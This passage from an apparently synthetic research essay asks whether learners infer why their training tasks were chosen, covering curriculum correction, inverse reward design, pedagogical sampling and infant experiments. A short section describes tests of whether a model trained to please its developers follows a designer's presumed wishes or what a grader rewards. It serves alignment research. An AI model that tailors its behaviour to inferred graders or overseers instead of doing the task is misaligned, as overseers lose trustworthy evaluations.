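In a racing game with invisible ice, Jiang and colleagues compared an adaptive curriculum with a corrected version, which trained the learner on chosen tracks but computed its rewards as if ice occurred at its true frequency. On tracks with realistic ice, the corrected version scored 616 and the uncorrected one 543. With ice on 40 percent of the track, the scores were 195 and 43. The researchers supplied the true frequency, so the learner did not have to infer why it was given certain tracks.

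The uncorrected curriculum also exposed the car to *less* ice than random sampling did. The researchers think this was because ice-free tracks offered larger returns, which led to larger estimates of regret. A learner that assumed its designers had added ice for practice would have corrected in the wrong direction, so a designer model that assumes the wrong purpose can perform worse than no designer model at all.

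Finally, a designer model can help explain why an expected kind of task is missing. Suppose that none of ten thousand puzzles contains a one-way door. A learner that starts from a uniform Beta(1,1) prior and updates only on counts will put the chance of a door in the next puzzle at 1 in 10,002. A learner with a designer model can also consider why there were no doors. Perhaps the designer's software could not draw them, and they will appear after an upgrade. The designer might also be saving them for the final exam, or might never have thought of them, in which case the scoring may not handle them sensibly. These explanations fit the ten thousand puzzles equally well but have different implications for the exam.

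### Between a flat distribution and a designer

There are several steps between having no model of the source of the tasks and having a full designer model.

| What the learner represents | Puzzle example | What it can predict after a change |
|---|---|---|
| A flat distribution | Every puzzle that the generator can draw is equally likely | More of the same |
| A hidden label | Each puzzle comes from source A, mostly short, or source B, mostly long | A switch between sources it has already met |
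| A mechanical selection rule | A script keeps the puzzles that a weak solver fails | The script's output with a stronger solver |
| An agent with purposes | A person wants a hard test and runs the script because it provides one | The person replaces the script when it stops producing hard puzzles |
| An agent who also models the learner | A person picks puzzles for what this learner will conclude from them | Choices that depend on what the person thinks the learner already believes |

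The steps can be hard to tell apart. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) notes that a teacher samples at random if every task has the same utility. A designer with no preference among the tasks produces the same data as a generator with no designer. The hidden label can also be mistaken for a purpose. If some training puzzles were marked "contest", a learner could associate that mark with long solutions without representing why anyone would want them in a contest.

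In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that an agent, unlike a mechanical rule, is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a wider pipe. A firm that sets prices to maximize profit is an agent, because it would set different prices if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to them.

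Thermostats are a harder case. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps working the same way, but its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues therefore classify the thermostat alone as a mechanism, but the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. The same distinction applies to the Sokoban filter, a script that kept levels a weak program failed to solve. The script would have kept those levels even if they had become useless for research, whereas the researchers would have changed the script. A system that models only the script has a selection rule, while one that also represents what would lead the researchers to change the script has a model of the designer.

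The last row of the table covers teachers. Researchers often model teaching recursively, with the teacher anticipating the learner's inferences and the learner taking this into account.

### A behavioral test

A network could hold any of these models implicitly, with no separate component for the designer's purpose, much as the coin networks made Bayesian predictions without anyone programming in Bayes' rule. Looking for a separate component is therefore a poor way to find a designer model. The test used below is whether the system's behavior changes when only its belief about the designer changes, with the task, inputs and scoring held fixed.

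The test adapts the approach Højmark and colleagues take to graders. They require the change of belief to be precise, so that it doesn't change other beliefs, and internalized, so that the model acts on the new belief rather than just reciting it.

They also require a contrast between two parties, because beliefs about one party spread to others. In early trials, they took a model that had been deliberately trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which European Union law favored a certain coding style. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse EU law, and it adopted the style. That is why later experiments, like the one on broken promises, set the two parties against each other. If $R(D_f,G_{\neg f})$ is how often a system does $f$ when it believes that the designer wants $f$ and the grader rewards the alternative, the quantity of interest is

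$$R(D_f,G_{\neg f})-R(D_{\neg f},G_f).$$

A positive value means that behavior follows the designer more than the grader, and a negative one means the reverse.

Some results of such a test are hard to interpret. A system that has learned to link source labels to tasks will respond when told that its puzzles now come from source B, even if it has no model of the designer. The new belief should therefore concern a purpose that was never paired with particular tasks in training. If behavior stays the same, the system may not have adopted the belief, or it may represent the designer without acting on that representation. A network that works only on puzzles cannot read documents about its designer, so testers would have to supply the evidence through the puzzles, which would usually change the network's task prior as well.

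### Inverse reward design

The most fully developed designer model covers the choice of a reward, which is part of a task because it defines success. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) starts with an example of a common failure. An engineer, Alice, writes a reward for a robot that should reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She thinks only about dirt and grass, so her reward doesn't penalize lava, and when the robot reaches lava it drives straight through.

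They propose that the robot should treat Alice's reward as evidence about what she wants. Her written reward is a *proxy*, with weights $\tilde w$ on features such as the number of steps on grass. Her true reward has weights $w^*$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature counts of the paths that the robot would take if it planned with the proxy in the training environment $\tilde M$. The likelihood is

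$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\propto\exp\bigl(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi\bigr).$$

A proxy is probable to the extent that the behavior it produces in the training environment scores well on the true reward. This is the exponential choice rule again, with the true reward as the purpose, the training environment as what Alice believes the robot will face, and the rewards she could have written as her options. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

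$$P(w^*\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{\exp(\beta\,w^{*\top}\tilde\phi)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*).$$

The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ sums the exponential over every proxy Alice could have written. It keeps the robot from favoring a true reward merely because everything scores well on it. The researchers approximate this term because computing it exactly takes a lot of compute, with a new planning problem to solve for each proxy. In one version, the robot works out how it would have behaved in the training environment and treats that behavior as a set of demonstrations from a person. The better it assumes Alice is at writing rewards, the more demonstrations it counts the behavior as.

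#### The lava example

To illustrate the lava case with invented numbers, suppose the weight on lava in Alice's true reward is $-10$, 0 or $+10$, each with probability one third at the start. The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero for every path under every proxy. Alice's proxy is therefore equally likely under all three weights, and the probabilities stay at one third. The robot has learned that Alice's proxy gives no evidence about whether she likes lava.

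Now suppose each step has a reward of $-1$, and the robot must choose between a four-step path that crosses one lava cell and a six-step detour. A robot that takes the proxy literally gives lava a weight of zero and prefers the short path, which scores $-4$ while the detour scores $-6$. So does a robot that averages over the three candidates, because the average weight on lava is also zero. The uncertainty makes a difference only if the robot plans cautiously. A robot that plans for the worst case takes the detour, because the short path then scores $-14$.

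Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combined their inference with this kind of worst-case planning. They tested it on grid maps where the training terrain was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test terrain included 5 percent lava. The robots reliably avoided lava when each terrain had its own indicator. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed about the lava cells, with one reading them as grass and the other as the target. The robots avoided these cells and went to the target on which both sensors agreed.

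In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements per cell and had no indicator for lava. The method still kept the robot off the lava when Alice's reward was a linear function of the raw measurements. It did noticeably worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

This caution also has a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that avoids unfamiliar lava will also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In *Active Inverse Reward Design*, Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018) describe a related problem with a flight-booking program. Alice tunes its reward until it picks the right flight from one list. The program never wrongly picks an overnight flight from that list, so she forgets to penalize them, and it later buys one because it is cheap. Her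 reward contains no information about how she feels about overnight flights. They propose asking her to choose from small sets of candidate rewards, including ones that lead to second-best flights. In simulations, this did better than the original method after as few as five questions. It still could not infer a weight for a feature, like lava, that was missing from the training environment.

A system can be cautious without a designer model. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against a whole set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one, without modeling why the designer wrote a particular proxy. A designer model ties the doubt to what the designer considered, so Alice's robot distrusts her reward on lava but still trusts it on grass.

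#### What the method receives in advance

The researchers supply most of the designer model in this work, and the robot infers only the purpose. They give the robot the training environment, the assumption that Alice had it in mind, and the set of rewards she could have written. They also give it a model of how she expected it to plan, a value of $\beta$ for how nearly rational she is, and a range of possible true rewards, which are weighted sums of given features. If nothing in that range comes close to what Alice wants, the robot cannot infer it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a simple pattern of errors and leave out systematic biases.

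Their tests did not check these assumptions against real designers. In the simpler experiments they drew the proxy at random, and in the harder ones they chose it themselves. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) had people write a separate reward for each of several environments. The method combined these rewards by multiplying their likelihoods, assuming that each reward depended only on the true reward and its own environment. Compared with writing a single reward for all the environments, this approach took 51.4 percent less time on average and led to 69.8 percent less regret in new environments.

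The gain is some evidence that the near-rational model suits real people, although part of it probably came from splitting a hard job into easier ones. The researchers also knew the right answer, because they had shown the participants which behavior to copy. Nobody has that answer to check against with an ordinary designer, and different purposes can often explain the same choices.

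## When the reason a task was chosen changes the right answer

In the puzzle examples, the reason behind a choice mattered because something later changed. The reason can also affect the right answer to a single problem in which nothing changes. The best-known case is the Monty Hall problem. A contestant faces three doors, one hiding a car and two hiding goats, and picks door 1. The host opens door 3 to show a goat, then lets the contestant switch to door 2.

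Switching wins two times in three if the host knows where the car is and always opens another door with a goat behind it. If the host opened one of the other two doors at random and happened to find a goat, switching wins only half the time, even though the contestant sees the same thing.

The difference lies in how probable the host's action was. A host who avoids the car has to open door 3 if the car is behind door 2, but can open either door 2 or door 3 if it is behind door 1. The doors start out equally likely, so

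$$P(\text{car behind 2}\mid\text{host opens 3})=\frac{1}{1+\tfrac12}=\frac23.$$

A host who picks at random opens door 3 half the time, wherever the car is. Each 1 in the formula then becomes $\tfrac12$, and the answer falls to $\tfrac12$. The answer changes again if the host offers a switch only to contestants who have picked the car, because switching then always loses.

Most people get the standard version of the Monty Hall problem wrong. In one study, only 13 percent of 228 people chose to switch. Pigeons that face the problem many times quickly learn to switch every time. They can learn this by tracking which choice wins more often, without any idea of what the host knows. Someone who plays once has no past results to use and must reason from the host's rule.

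The rule doesn't have to come from an agent, since a machine that always opened a losing door would give the same odds. Considering the host's purpose helps when nobody has stated the rule. A contestant who suspects that the host wants to keep the car has reason to be wary of the offer to switch.

### When a learner can ignore the selection

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when people who analyze incomplete data can ignore the process that made it incomplete. Write $y_{\text{obs}}$ for the data the learner sees, $y_{\text{mis}}$ for the data that stay hidden, and $r$ for the pattern of what is visible and what is not. The selection rule may have unknown settings $\phi$. Rubin's first condition is that

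$$P(r\mid y_{\text{obs}},y_{\text{mis}},\phi)=P(r\mid y_{\text{obs}},\phi)$$

for every possible value of the hidden data. In other words, given what the learner can see, the hidden part makes no difference to the chance of this selection. The second condition is that the learner's prior beliefs about $\phi$ are independent of its prior beliefs about whatever it wants to learn. If both conditions hold, the selection contributes the same factor to every hypothesis and cancels out of Bayes' rule. The selection is then *ignorable*.

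The random host meets both conditions, because the chance of opening door 3 is one half wherever the car is. A contestant who reasons only that the car is not behind door 3 therefore gets the right answer, one half. Most people give the same answer for the host who avoids the car, but there it is wrong because that host's choice depends on where the car is.

The Sokoban filter is ignorable in this sense for a learner whose task is to solve a level. Whether a weak program fails depends on the layout, which the learner can see, so knowing about the filter doesn't change which moves are correct. The reason a task was chosen can change the right answer when someone picks tasks according to a fact that the learner needs but cannot see.

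### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

Psychologists who study learning from examples distinguish several assumptions about how an example was chosen. Under *weak sampling*, someone picks an item without regard to the concept and then says whether it fits. Under *strong sampling*, someone picks the item from those that fit. Under *pedagogical sampling*, a teacher who knows the concept picks an example to help the learner identify it.

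In a small example, concept 1 covers only item $a$, concept 2 covers both $a$ and $b$, and the two are equally likely. The learner sees $a$ and hears that it fits the true concept.

Under weak sampling, $a$ was equally likely to come up whichever concept is true, and it fits both, so the probability of concept 1 stays at $\tfrac12$. Under strong sampling, concept 1 always produces $a$ but concept 2 produces it only half the time, so the probability of concept 1 rises to $1/(1+\tfrac12)=\tfrac23$. The arithmetic is the same as in the Monty Hall problem.

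For pedagogical sampling, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, model a teacher and a learner who reason about each other. With $e$ for the example and $c$ for the concept, the two equations are

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\propto P_{\text{learner}}(c\mid e)^{\alpha},$$

$$P_{\text{learner}}(c\mid e)\propto P_{\text{teacher}}(e\mid c)\,P(c).$$

The teacher favors examples that would lead the learner to the right concept, and the learner takes this into account. The exponent $\alpha$ works like $\beta$ in the designer model, so a higher value makes the teacher favor the best example more strongly.

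We can solve the equations by starting with a learner who assumes strong sampling and setting $\alpha=1$. This learner gives concept 2 a probability of $\tfrac13$ after seeing $a$ and 1 after seeing $b$. A teacher of concept 2 therefore shows $a$ and $b$ in the ratio $\tfrac13$ to 1, so $a$ appears a quarter of the time. A teacher of concept 1 can only show $a$. A learner who knows this and sees $a$ gives concept 1 a probability of $1/(1+\tfrac14)=\tfrac45$.

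| Assumption | Chance of $a$ under concept 1 | Chance of $a$ under concept 2 | Probability of concept 1 after $a$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Strong sampling | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Pedagogical sampling, one round | 1 | 1/4 | 4/5 |

The learner reasons that a teacher with concept 2 in mind would probably have shown $b$. Further rounds of this reasoning give $\tfrac67$, then $\tfrac89$, and approach certainty. One round with $\alpha=2$ gives $\tfrac{10}{11}$, and one round with $\alpha=1$ that starts from weak sampling gives $\tfrac34$. The learner therefore needs to know how the teacher reasons, not just that a teacher chose the example. Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch (2017), in *Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples*, note that the equations generally have many solutions. Shafto and colleagues suggest starting from a teacher who picks at random among the examples that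 fit, as in the calculation above.

#### Does the learner need to model the teacher?

A learner can benefit from a good teacher without modeling the teacher. In one experiment, Milli and colleagues trained a neural network to find the edges of a hidden rectangle from random points inside it. They then trained a second network to choose points for the first, and it learned to give points near opposite corners, as people tend to do. The first network could work out the rectangle from two of these points, even though it had been trained on random points rather than points chosen by a teacher.

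Demonstrations can help in the same way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, asked some people to walk to a goal on a grid and others to show a partner where the goal was. For two of the three goals, the people showing a partner were more likely to take a path that ruled out the other goals. In a second experiment, with colored tiles that were safe or dangerous, people who were showing took detours through the safe colors or even walked in loops. Standard programs for inferring rewards from behavior learned better from these demonstrations, even though they assume that the person is simply doing the task.

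Modeling the teacher can add to this benefit. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, report that people in the original rectangle experiments did worse with helpful points when told the points were random. The points were the same, so the difference came from what people believed about how they were chosen.

Ouyang and Frank also asked 40 people to teach text patterns, such as "exactly five digits", by giving examples. The teachers often paired a string that fit the pattern with one that nearly fit, such as 12345 and 1234. On these examples, a simulated learner that expected helpful teaching generally did better than one that assumed weak sampling, with an accuracy of 0.8 versus 0.25 in one case. At worst the two did about equally well. But each learner had only three candidate patterns, and the researchers built the model of the teacher from other people's examples, so the learner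 did not have to discover how people teach.

A full model of the teacher may also be unnecessary. In *Pedagogical Demonstrations and Pragmatic Learning in Artificial Tutor-Learner Interactions*, Caselles-Dupré, Chetouani and Sigaud (2022) gave the learner in a toy game with colored balls a simple rule. If the tutor's choices were less probable than average five times in a row, the learner concluded that the common balls the tutor was avoiding were irrelevant to the goal. This rule detects biased selection without representing what the tutor wants or believes. This learner, paired with a tutor that chose clear demonstrations, did best of the four pairings they tried.

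### What children infer from a selection

Experiments suggest that children use information about how examples were selected from a very early age. Suppose a child hears a new word used for three chili peppers in a row. The word could mean chili peppers or peppers in general. If it meant peppers in general and the speaker picked examples at random, three chilis would be a coincidence, so strong sampling favors the narrower meaning.

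In 2007, the psychologists Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum taught adults and children names for new kinds of objects. In one condition a knowledgeable teacher chose the examples, and in the other the learners chose them. Both adults and children gave the words narrower meanings when the teacher chose the examples. The difference was about 1.5 standard deviations for 14 adults and 1.2 for 24 children. These are large effects from small samples, and the confidence interval for adults runs from 0.01 to 2.97.

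Infants can respond to a selection even when nobody explains it. In *Infants consider both the sample and the sampling process in inductive generalization*, Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz (2010) tested 130 infants averaging 15 months old. An experimenter took blue balls from a box of blue and yellow balls, which the infant could see through a window, and squeezed each one to make it squeak. The infant then got a yellow ball, which did not squeak. An infant who squeezed it presumably expected it to squeak.

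An experimenter took three blue balls that squeaked out of a box of blue and yellow balls. When three-quarters of the balls in the box were blue, 80 percent of infants squeezed a yellow ball. When only a quarter were blue, 33 percent did. Drawing three blue balls is unremarkable if most of the balls are blue, but if few are, it suggests that the experimenter was picking out the balls that squeak and that the yellow ones don't.

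Gweon and colleagues found that when the experimenter took just one blue ball from the mostly yellow box, 82 percent of infants squeezed the yellow ball, compared with 47 percent after two blue balls and 38 percent after three. It made no difference if the experimenter squeezed the single ball six times, so the infants weren't just responding to the amount of squeaking.

In another condition, the experimenter turned the mostly yellow box upside down and shook it until three blue balls fell out. The sample was as unlikely as before, but now it looked random, and 76 percent of infants squeezed the yellow ball. The infants responded to the random selection that the shaking suggested, but the researchers had planned the sample by hiding those three balls in a separate compartment.

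A short formula fits these results:

$$L=\frac{\beta^n}{\alpha+(1-\alpha)\beta^n}.$$

$L$ is the ratio of the sample's probability if all the balls squeak to its probability if only the blue ones do. The fraction of blue balls is $\beta$, and $n$ is the number drawn. Here $\alpha$, which had a different meaning earlier, is the prior probability that the experimenter is choosing only from balls that squeak. With $\alpha=0$, which is weak sampling, $L$ is always 1 and the sample gives no evidence about whether the yellow balls squeak. With $\alpha=\tfrac12$ and three blue balls drawn, $L$ is 0.59 for the mostly blue box and 0.03 for the mostly yellow one.

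Across eight conditions, predictions with $\alpha=\tfrac12$ correlated at 0.97 with how often infants squeezed. The correlation was 0.92 for predictions based on infants always assuming strong sampling, and $-0.07$ for predictions based on them always assuming weak sampling. The infants did not treat every sample as random, but it remains unclear whether they expected deliberate choices from the start or inferred them from the balls.

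The experiment also does not show whether the infants represented the experimenter's purpose. Gweon and colleagues point out that a learner who thought the experimenter was teaching would behave in much the same way in this task. According to *The diversity effect in inductive reasoning depends on sampling assumptions*, strong and helpful sampling lead to different conclusions in some contexts but not in others. When the conclusions are the same, an experiment can show that people use a selection rule, but it is poor evidence that they model the designer.

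Kushnir, Xu and Wellman (2010), in *Young Children Use Statistical Sampling to Infer the Preferences of Other People*, came closer by asking what someone wanted. Three- and four-year-olds watched a squirrel puppet take five red discs from a box. They then had to pick the toy the squirrel liked from a red disc, a blue flower and a yellow cylinder. Each child did this twice with different objects, so guessing would average 0.67 correct choices out of two. *The Child as Econometrician* (Lucas, Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) reports averages of 0.96 when the box held only red discs, 1.29 when half the toys were red discs, and 1.67 when 18 percent were.

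The puppet took the same five discs each time, and only the options available to it changed. Toddlers made a similar inference. The Association for Psychological Science's *Preschoolers Use Statistics to Understand Others* describes an experiment in which an adult played happily with five toys of one kind. The toddlers concluded that the adult preferred those toys if they were scarce in the box, but not otherwise.

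Lucas and colleagues explained the preschoolers' answers with the same exponential choice rule that appears in the designer model, using the toys in the box as the options. The predictions were close, though three averages are a weak test. When the box held only red discs, the squirrel's choice was no evidence of a preference under the model, but the children leaned slightly toward the disc. That could be chance, or, as Lucas and colleagues suggest, the children may have thought the squirrel was free to take nothing, which would make even a red disc from an all-red box a sign that the squirrel liked it.

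### The cost of assuming a teacher

A learner who trusts a teacher can learn from what the teacher leaves out. If a toy had a second function, a helpful teacher who knew about it would have shown it, so the omission is evidence that there isn't one. This inference saves the learner time if the teacher is thorough and misleads the learner otherwise.

In *The double-edged sword of pedagogy*, Bonawitz, Shafto and colleagues (2011) tested this on 85 preschoolers with a toy that could squeak, light up, play music and show a reversed image in a mirror. For one group, the experimenter announced that she would show how the toy worked and demonstrated only the squeak. For a second group, she did the same but broke off right afterward, saying she had forgotten to write something down. With a third group, she seemed to discover the squeak by accident, and with a fourth, she demonstrated nothing. She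 then encouraged all the children to figure out how the toy worked and left them to play.

The children who received the full lesson found an average of 0.72 of the three other functions, compared with 1.3, 1.2 and 1.15 in the other groups. They also tried fewer kinds of action, averaging 4.0, while the other groups averaged between 5.3 and 6.15. The interrupted group is the most informative comparison because those children got almost the same lesson but had a reason to think it was incomplete.

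In a second experiment, with 64 children, some overheard a lesson meant for someone else. Those who overheard a lesson for another child found, on average, 0.75 of the toy's other functions, not much more than the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who overheard a lesson for an adult found 1.31. Bonawitz and colleagues think the children expected a teacher to fit the lesson to what the listener already knew, and assumed another child knew about as much as they did. The researchers could not rule out that the children paid less attention when the listener was their own parent, although the children learned to make the toy squeak equally well in both cases.

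*Pedagogy Does Not Necessarily Constrain Exploration* (2025) cites earlier work in which a teacher's open-ended questions conveyed relevant knowledge without reducing later exploration.

The children's reasoning was sound, but the experimenter had deliberately withheld three functions. A system that assumed its designer was a thorough teacher could make the same mistake with the ten thousand puzzles that contained no one-way doors. It would be more confident than the learner that only counts, and would be wrong if the designer had saved one-way doors for the exam.

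### Curricula that skew what a system infers

Selection causes a similar problem in machine learning when builders choose training tasks to give a system useful practice. Jiang and colleagues call it *curriculum-induced covariate shift*, because the curriculum creates a covariate shift, a mismatch between the inputs the system trains on and those it receives in use.

Their icy roads are easier to follow with some invented numbers. Ice covers 1 percent of real roads but 50 percent of training roads. A shiny surface appears on 90 percent of icy roads and 10 percent of clear ones. For a car that has learned the training frequencies, the chance that a shiny road is icy is

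$$\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=0.90.$$

On real roads it is

$$\frac{0.9\times0.01}{0.9\times0.01+0.1\times0.99}\approx0.083.$$

The car has correctly learned how often shiny roads are icy in training, but eleven out of twelve shiny roads it meets in use will be clear. The selection is not ignorable because the builders picked training roads by whether they had ice, which the car cannot see. If they had added extra shiny roads without checking for ice, the chance of ice on a shiny road in training would have stayed at 0.083, and the car could have learned that figure.

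The car could correct its estimate if it had both frequencies. It would divide its training odds of 9 to 1 by 99, giving odds of 1 to 11. This correction would not depend on why the builders added ice.

#### Correcting the training from outside

The builders can also make the correction themselves. The simplest way, which Jiang and colleagues call *naive grounding*, is to draw the hidden facts at their real frequencies and let the curriculum set everything else. This worked well in their fruit game, where the hidden fact was whether the apple or the banana was correct. The uncorrected curriculum kept switching the correct fruit to maintain the learner's high regret, and the learner did worse than with random sampling. When the builders drew the correct fruit at its real frequency, the curriculum could still gradually increase the number of rooms, and the learner solved more complicated layouts.

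With ice, naive grounding has a clear drawback. A car that meets ice as rarely as real drivers do gets little practice on it. The corrected curriculum that Jiang and colleagues used in their racing game avoids this. They call it SAMPLR, short for Sample-Matched Prioritized Level Replay, and its aim is to maximize

$$\overline U_{\mathcal D}(\pi)=\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mathcal D}\bigl[\overline U(\pi\mid\tau)\bigr].$$

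Here $\tau$ is a history of what the car has seen and done, and $\mathcal D$ is the skewed mix of histories that the curriculum produces. $\overline U(\pi\mid\tau)$ is the average reward that strategy $\pi$ would earn after that history if ice occurred at its real frequency.

In the driving experiment, the car drives on a track that the curriculum picked. At each step, the training program calculates the probability of each ice pattern from the real frequency of ice and the car's history. It draws one pattern using these probabilities, sets up a second simulator with that pattern and the same physical state as the first, and tries the car's action there. The car learns from the reward and next state in the second simulator. In the invented example, 90 percent of the shiny training roads have ice, but the second simulator would contain ice only about one time in twelve.

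Jiang and colleagues prove that if this process reaches equilibrium, the learner performs close to the best possible on every kind of track that can occur, including rare ones. The proof assumes that the curriculum finds the tracks where the learner's regret is greatest and that the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal strategy for them.

They tested the method on simulated Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complicated than the training tracks. Ice made braking and accelerating impossible. About 6 percent of the track was icy on average under the "real" frequencies. The scores below are averages over ten training runs.

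| Ice on the test track | Random sampling | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real frequency | 581 | 618 | 616 |
| 20 percent | 332 | 363 | 393 |
| 40 percent | 95 | 75 | 195 |
| 60 percent | −76 | −79 | −1 |
| 80 percent | −131 | −139 | −111 |

The uncorrected curriculum did worst at every level of ice. SAMPLR matched naive grounding at the real frequency of ice and did better on icier tracks, with the clearest gains at 40 and 60 percent ice. SAMPLR also gave the car more ice per stretch of track than the other methods, so the extra practice apparently helped without making the car too cautious in normal conditions. The car didn't drive well under any method when most of the track was ice.

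A car trained this way ends up with a task prior that fits real roads, although its training roads were much icier. The training program made the whole correction, so the car's network needed no representation of the designers. Someone who compared the car's behavior with its training set might wrongly conclude that the network had inferred how the designers chose the roads and corrected for it.

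To use the method, builders must be able to reset the simulator to any state and must know how often the hidden facts occur in reality. Jiang and colleagues suggest estimating these frequencies from samples when nobody knows them, but their driving test used the exact frequencies and a perfect second simulator. Builders who misjudge how often ice really occurs will pass that mistake on to the car.

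SAMPLR adapts off-belief learning, a method for cooperative games that trains each player as if its partner's past moves had followed a fixed policy, such as random play. This stops the players from developing private codes. SAMPLR treats the curriculum as the partner. The car's rewards no longer depend on why the curriculum picked a track, so the car gains nothing by inferring the reason. This might help maintain a system's restrictions, but Jiang and colleagues did not test whether their networks represented the designers anyway.

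## What evidence and capacity the inference to a designer requires

In most of the cases so far, the learner had some help in judging how someone had chosen its examples. Researchers built the right assumption into a program, or a child could see the box and the experimenter's hand. A system that has only its tasks would have to infer that some selection took place, that an agent did the selecting, and what the agent wanted. Each inference requires more evidence and more prior assumptions than the one before.

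### Noticing that a selection took place

An observer can tell that a sample was selected only by comparing it with what an unselected sample would look like. The infants in the squeaky-ball experiment could see the other balls in the box. A system that receives ten thousand puzzles, 90 percent of them with short solutions, cannot see what the generator produced before any filtering. The generator might make short puzzles 90 percent of the time, without any filtering. It might instead make them 30 percent of the time, with a filter that keeps every short puzzle and one in 21 long puzzles. The filtered set would then also contain $0.3/(0.3+0.7/21)=90$ percent short puzzles, so the system could not distinguish the two cases however many more puzzles it received.

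The system therefore needs a baseline from another source, such as unfiltered puzzles or information about what puzzle generators usually produce. For example, if it had learned how long the shortest path through a random maze usually is, a set of mazes whose shortest paths were all extremely long would be evidence of selection.

Even a clear departure from the baseline shows only that something favored certain tasks. A generator that crashes on long puzzles leaves the same set of puzzles as a person who deletes the long ones.

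### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described two ways to predict what a system will do. An observer can take the *physical stance* and work from the system's physical makeup and the laws of physics, or take the *intentional stance*, which means treating the system as a rational agent and expecting it to do whatever serves its goals, given its beliefs. People can take the intentional stance toward a chess computer to help predict its moves without settling whether it really believes anything.

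*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turned this idea into a calculation. The paper starts from three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws explain why a falling stone's path is a parabola, while supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground does not. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple. The intentional stance suits game-playing computers. For example, the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo is easy to describe by its goal, winning at Go, while a description of its mechanism would be mostly a huge list of numbers.

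In the calculation, a *device* maps inputs directly to outputs, and an *agent* picks outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. The observer doesn't know which device or which goal to consider, and so averages over many of each. This gives two *mixtures*. $M_d$ is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over devices, and $M_g$ is its probability averaged over agents. If the observer starts out undecided between the two,

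$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behavior})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}.$$

#### Ten choices of task

Suppose a learner practices four types of puzzle. Before each round, a scoreboard ranks the types by how well the learner does on them, and something picks one type for the round. An observer considers four possible purposes for the pick: to train the learner's weakest type, to set a moderate challenge with the second-weakest, to give an easy warm-up with the second-strongest, or to show off the strongest. Over ten rounds, the pick is always the weakest type, which fits only the first purpose.

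For the agent mixture, let $\varepsilon$ be the agent's error rate, and treat all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that an agent with the fitting purpose gets all ten choices right is

$$\int_0^1(1-\varepsilon)^{10}\,d\varepsilon=\frac1{11}.$$

The four purposes are equally likely, so $M_g$ is about $\tfrac14\times\tfrac1{11}=\tfrac1{44}$. Agents with the other three purposes would have to make ten mistakes in a row, so they add almost nothing to $M_g$.

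For each context, which here is the scoreboard, a device has a fixed probability of picking each type. The observer starts by treating all possible sets of these probabilities as equally likely. After a device has made $n$ choices in a context, $n_i$ of them type $i$, the observer expects type $i$ next with probability $(n_i+1)/(n+4)$. This is the same rule as for the coin networks, with four outcomes instead of two.

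If the scoreboard never changes, the weakest type is the same every time, and the device mixture soon learns to expect it:

$$M_d=\frac14\times\frac25\times\frac36\times\cdots\times\frac{10}{13}=\frac1{286}.$$

The choices favor an agent by a factor of only $286/44=6.5$. If all ten scoreboards differ, each choice is the first in its context and has probability $\tfrac14$, so $M_d=1/4^{10}$, or about one in a million, and the factor is close to 24,000.

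Choices can thus reveal a purpose far better when circumstances vary than when they repeat. With an unchanging scoreboard, it would take 754 choices to match the evidence from ten choices made with varied scoreboards. Even the factor of 6.5 depends on which rules the device mixture contains. If the mixture consisted of just four rules, "always pick type 1" and so on, each with an unknown error rate, it too would give 1/44, and the repeated choices would be no evidence for an agent.

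Ten thousand puzzles that somebody picked in one afternoon for one purpose resemble the case where the scoreboard never changes. Tasks that somebody picks over months, as the learner improves and the project's needs change, are closer to the case where it does. But the learner also has to know the circumstances in which each task was chosen. If it couldn't see the scoreboard, neither a simple device nor a simple purpose would explain the mix of puzzle types.

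#### The gridworld tests

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated grid with walls and four colored balloons. An experimenter moved a triangle around the grid, and the program compared the two explanations of its path. The devices reacted only to the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it, while each agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture gave to the path, so lower is better. A score lower by 2.3 means that the mixture gave the path about ten times the probability.

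| Path of the triangle | Device score | Agent score |
|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Along the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Toward one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

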